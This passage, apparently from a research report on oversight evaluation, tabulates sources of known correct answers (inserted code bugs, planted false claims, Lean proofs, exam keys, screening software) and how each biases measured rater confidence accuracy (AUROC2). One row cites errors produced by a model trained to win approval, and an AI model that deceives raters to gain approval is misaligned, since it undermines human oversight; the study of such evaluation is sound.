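The table compares the main sources of correct answers. "Too high" means AUROC2 measured with that source would probably exceed its value on hard-to-verify work. Where nobody recorded raters' confidence, the last column gives the likely bias if someone did.

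| Case | Who knows the answer | Why they can know it | Natural errors? | Confidence recorded? | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden claims in research reports (Huang and colleagues) | The researchers | They made the false claims and checked narrow true ones | No | Yes, but not scored | Too high if real flaws are less checkable; the excess of false claims can push it either way |
| Bugs inserted in code (McAleese and colleagues) | The contractor who wrote the bug | The contractor changed the code | No | No | Possibly too low, because a critic had to miss the bug |
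| Database queries (Venkat and Anjali) | The researchers, or a language model for natural errors | They broke correct answers | Both kinds | Yes, by the system | Too high on planted errors |
| Exam and reading questions (Bowman and colleagues) | The makers of existing answer keys | They had knowledge or time that raters lacked | Yes | Yes | Too high, because raters know some answers or know what they haven't read |
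| Arguments and programs (Wen and colleagues) | Untimed readers; test suites | More time and more tests | Yes, from a model trained to win approval | Yes, on one scale | Uncertain; payments encouraged claims of certainty |
| Law, surgery and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | Subject experts | They wrote or reviewed the questions | Yes | Yes, three times | Probably too high for open-ended work |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Question writers and reviewers | Specialist knowledge | Yes | Yes, by models | Too low from random errors in the key; too high from shared ones |
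| Retina photographs (Krause and colleagues) | Three specialists | They discussed their disagreements | Yes | No | Too high if raters miss the same signs as the specialists |
| Formal proofs | A computer | Lean checks every step | Yes | No | Favours raters who are surer when they accept |
| Research ideas (Si and colleagues) | Later reviewers | Someone carried out the idea | Yes | Not for a question with a definite answer | Uncertain; untried ideas get no label |
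| Crowdsourcing gold questions | The company | It chose questions with known answers | Varies | Usually not | Too high if workers recognise the questions |
| Airport screening (Riz à Porta and colleagues) | The screening software | It inserted the threat | No | No | Too high, because some threats look unrealistic |
| Mammograms added to clinical work (Evans and colleagues) | The researchers | They knew which images showed cancer | Yes | No | Probably small for clinical work |

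Biases in opposite directions can cancel by accident. Suppose the unbiased rater introduced at the start has a true AUROC2 of 0.66 on real work, but 0.80 on the auditor's easier gold items. If the key is also wrong at random on 10% of those items, the label-error formula from the section on Humanity's Last Exam gives an observed score of 0.68, close to the rater's true score on real work. Correcting the key without making the items harder would raise the observed score to 0.80, which is accurate for the gold items but further from the rater's score on real work.
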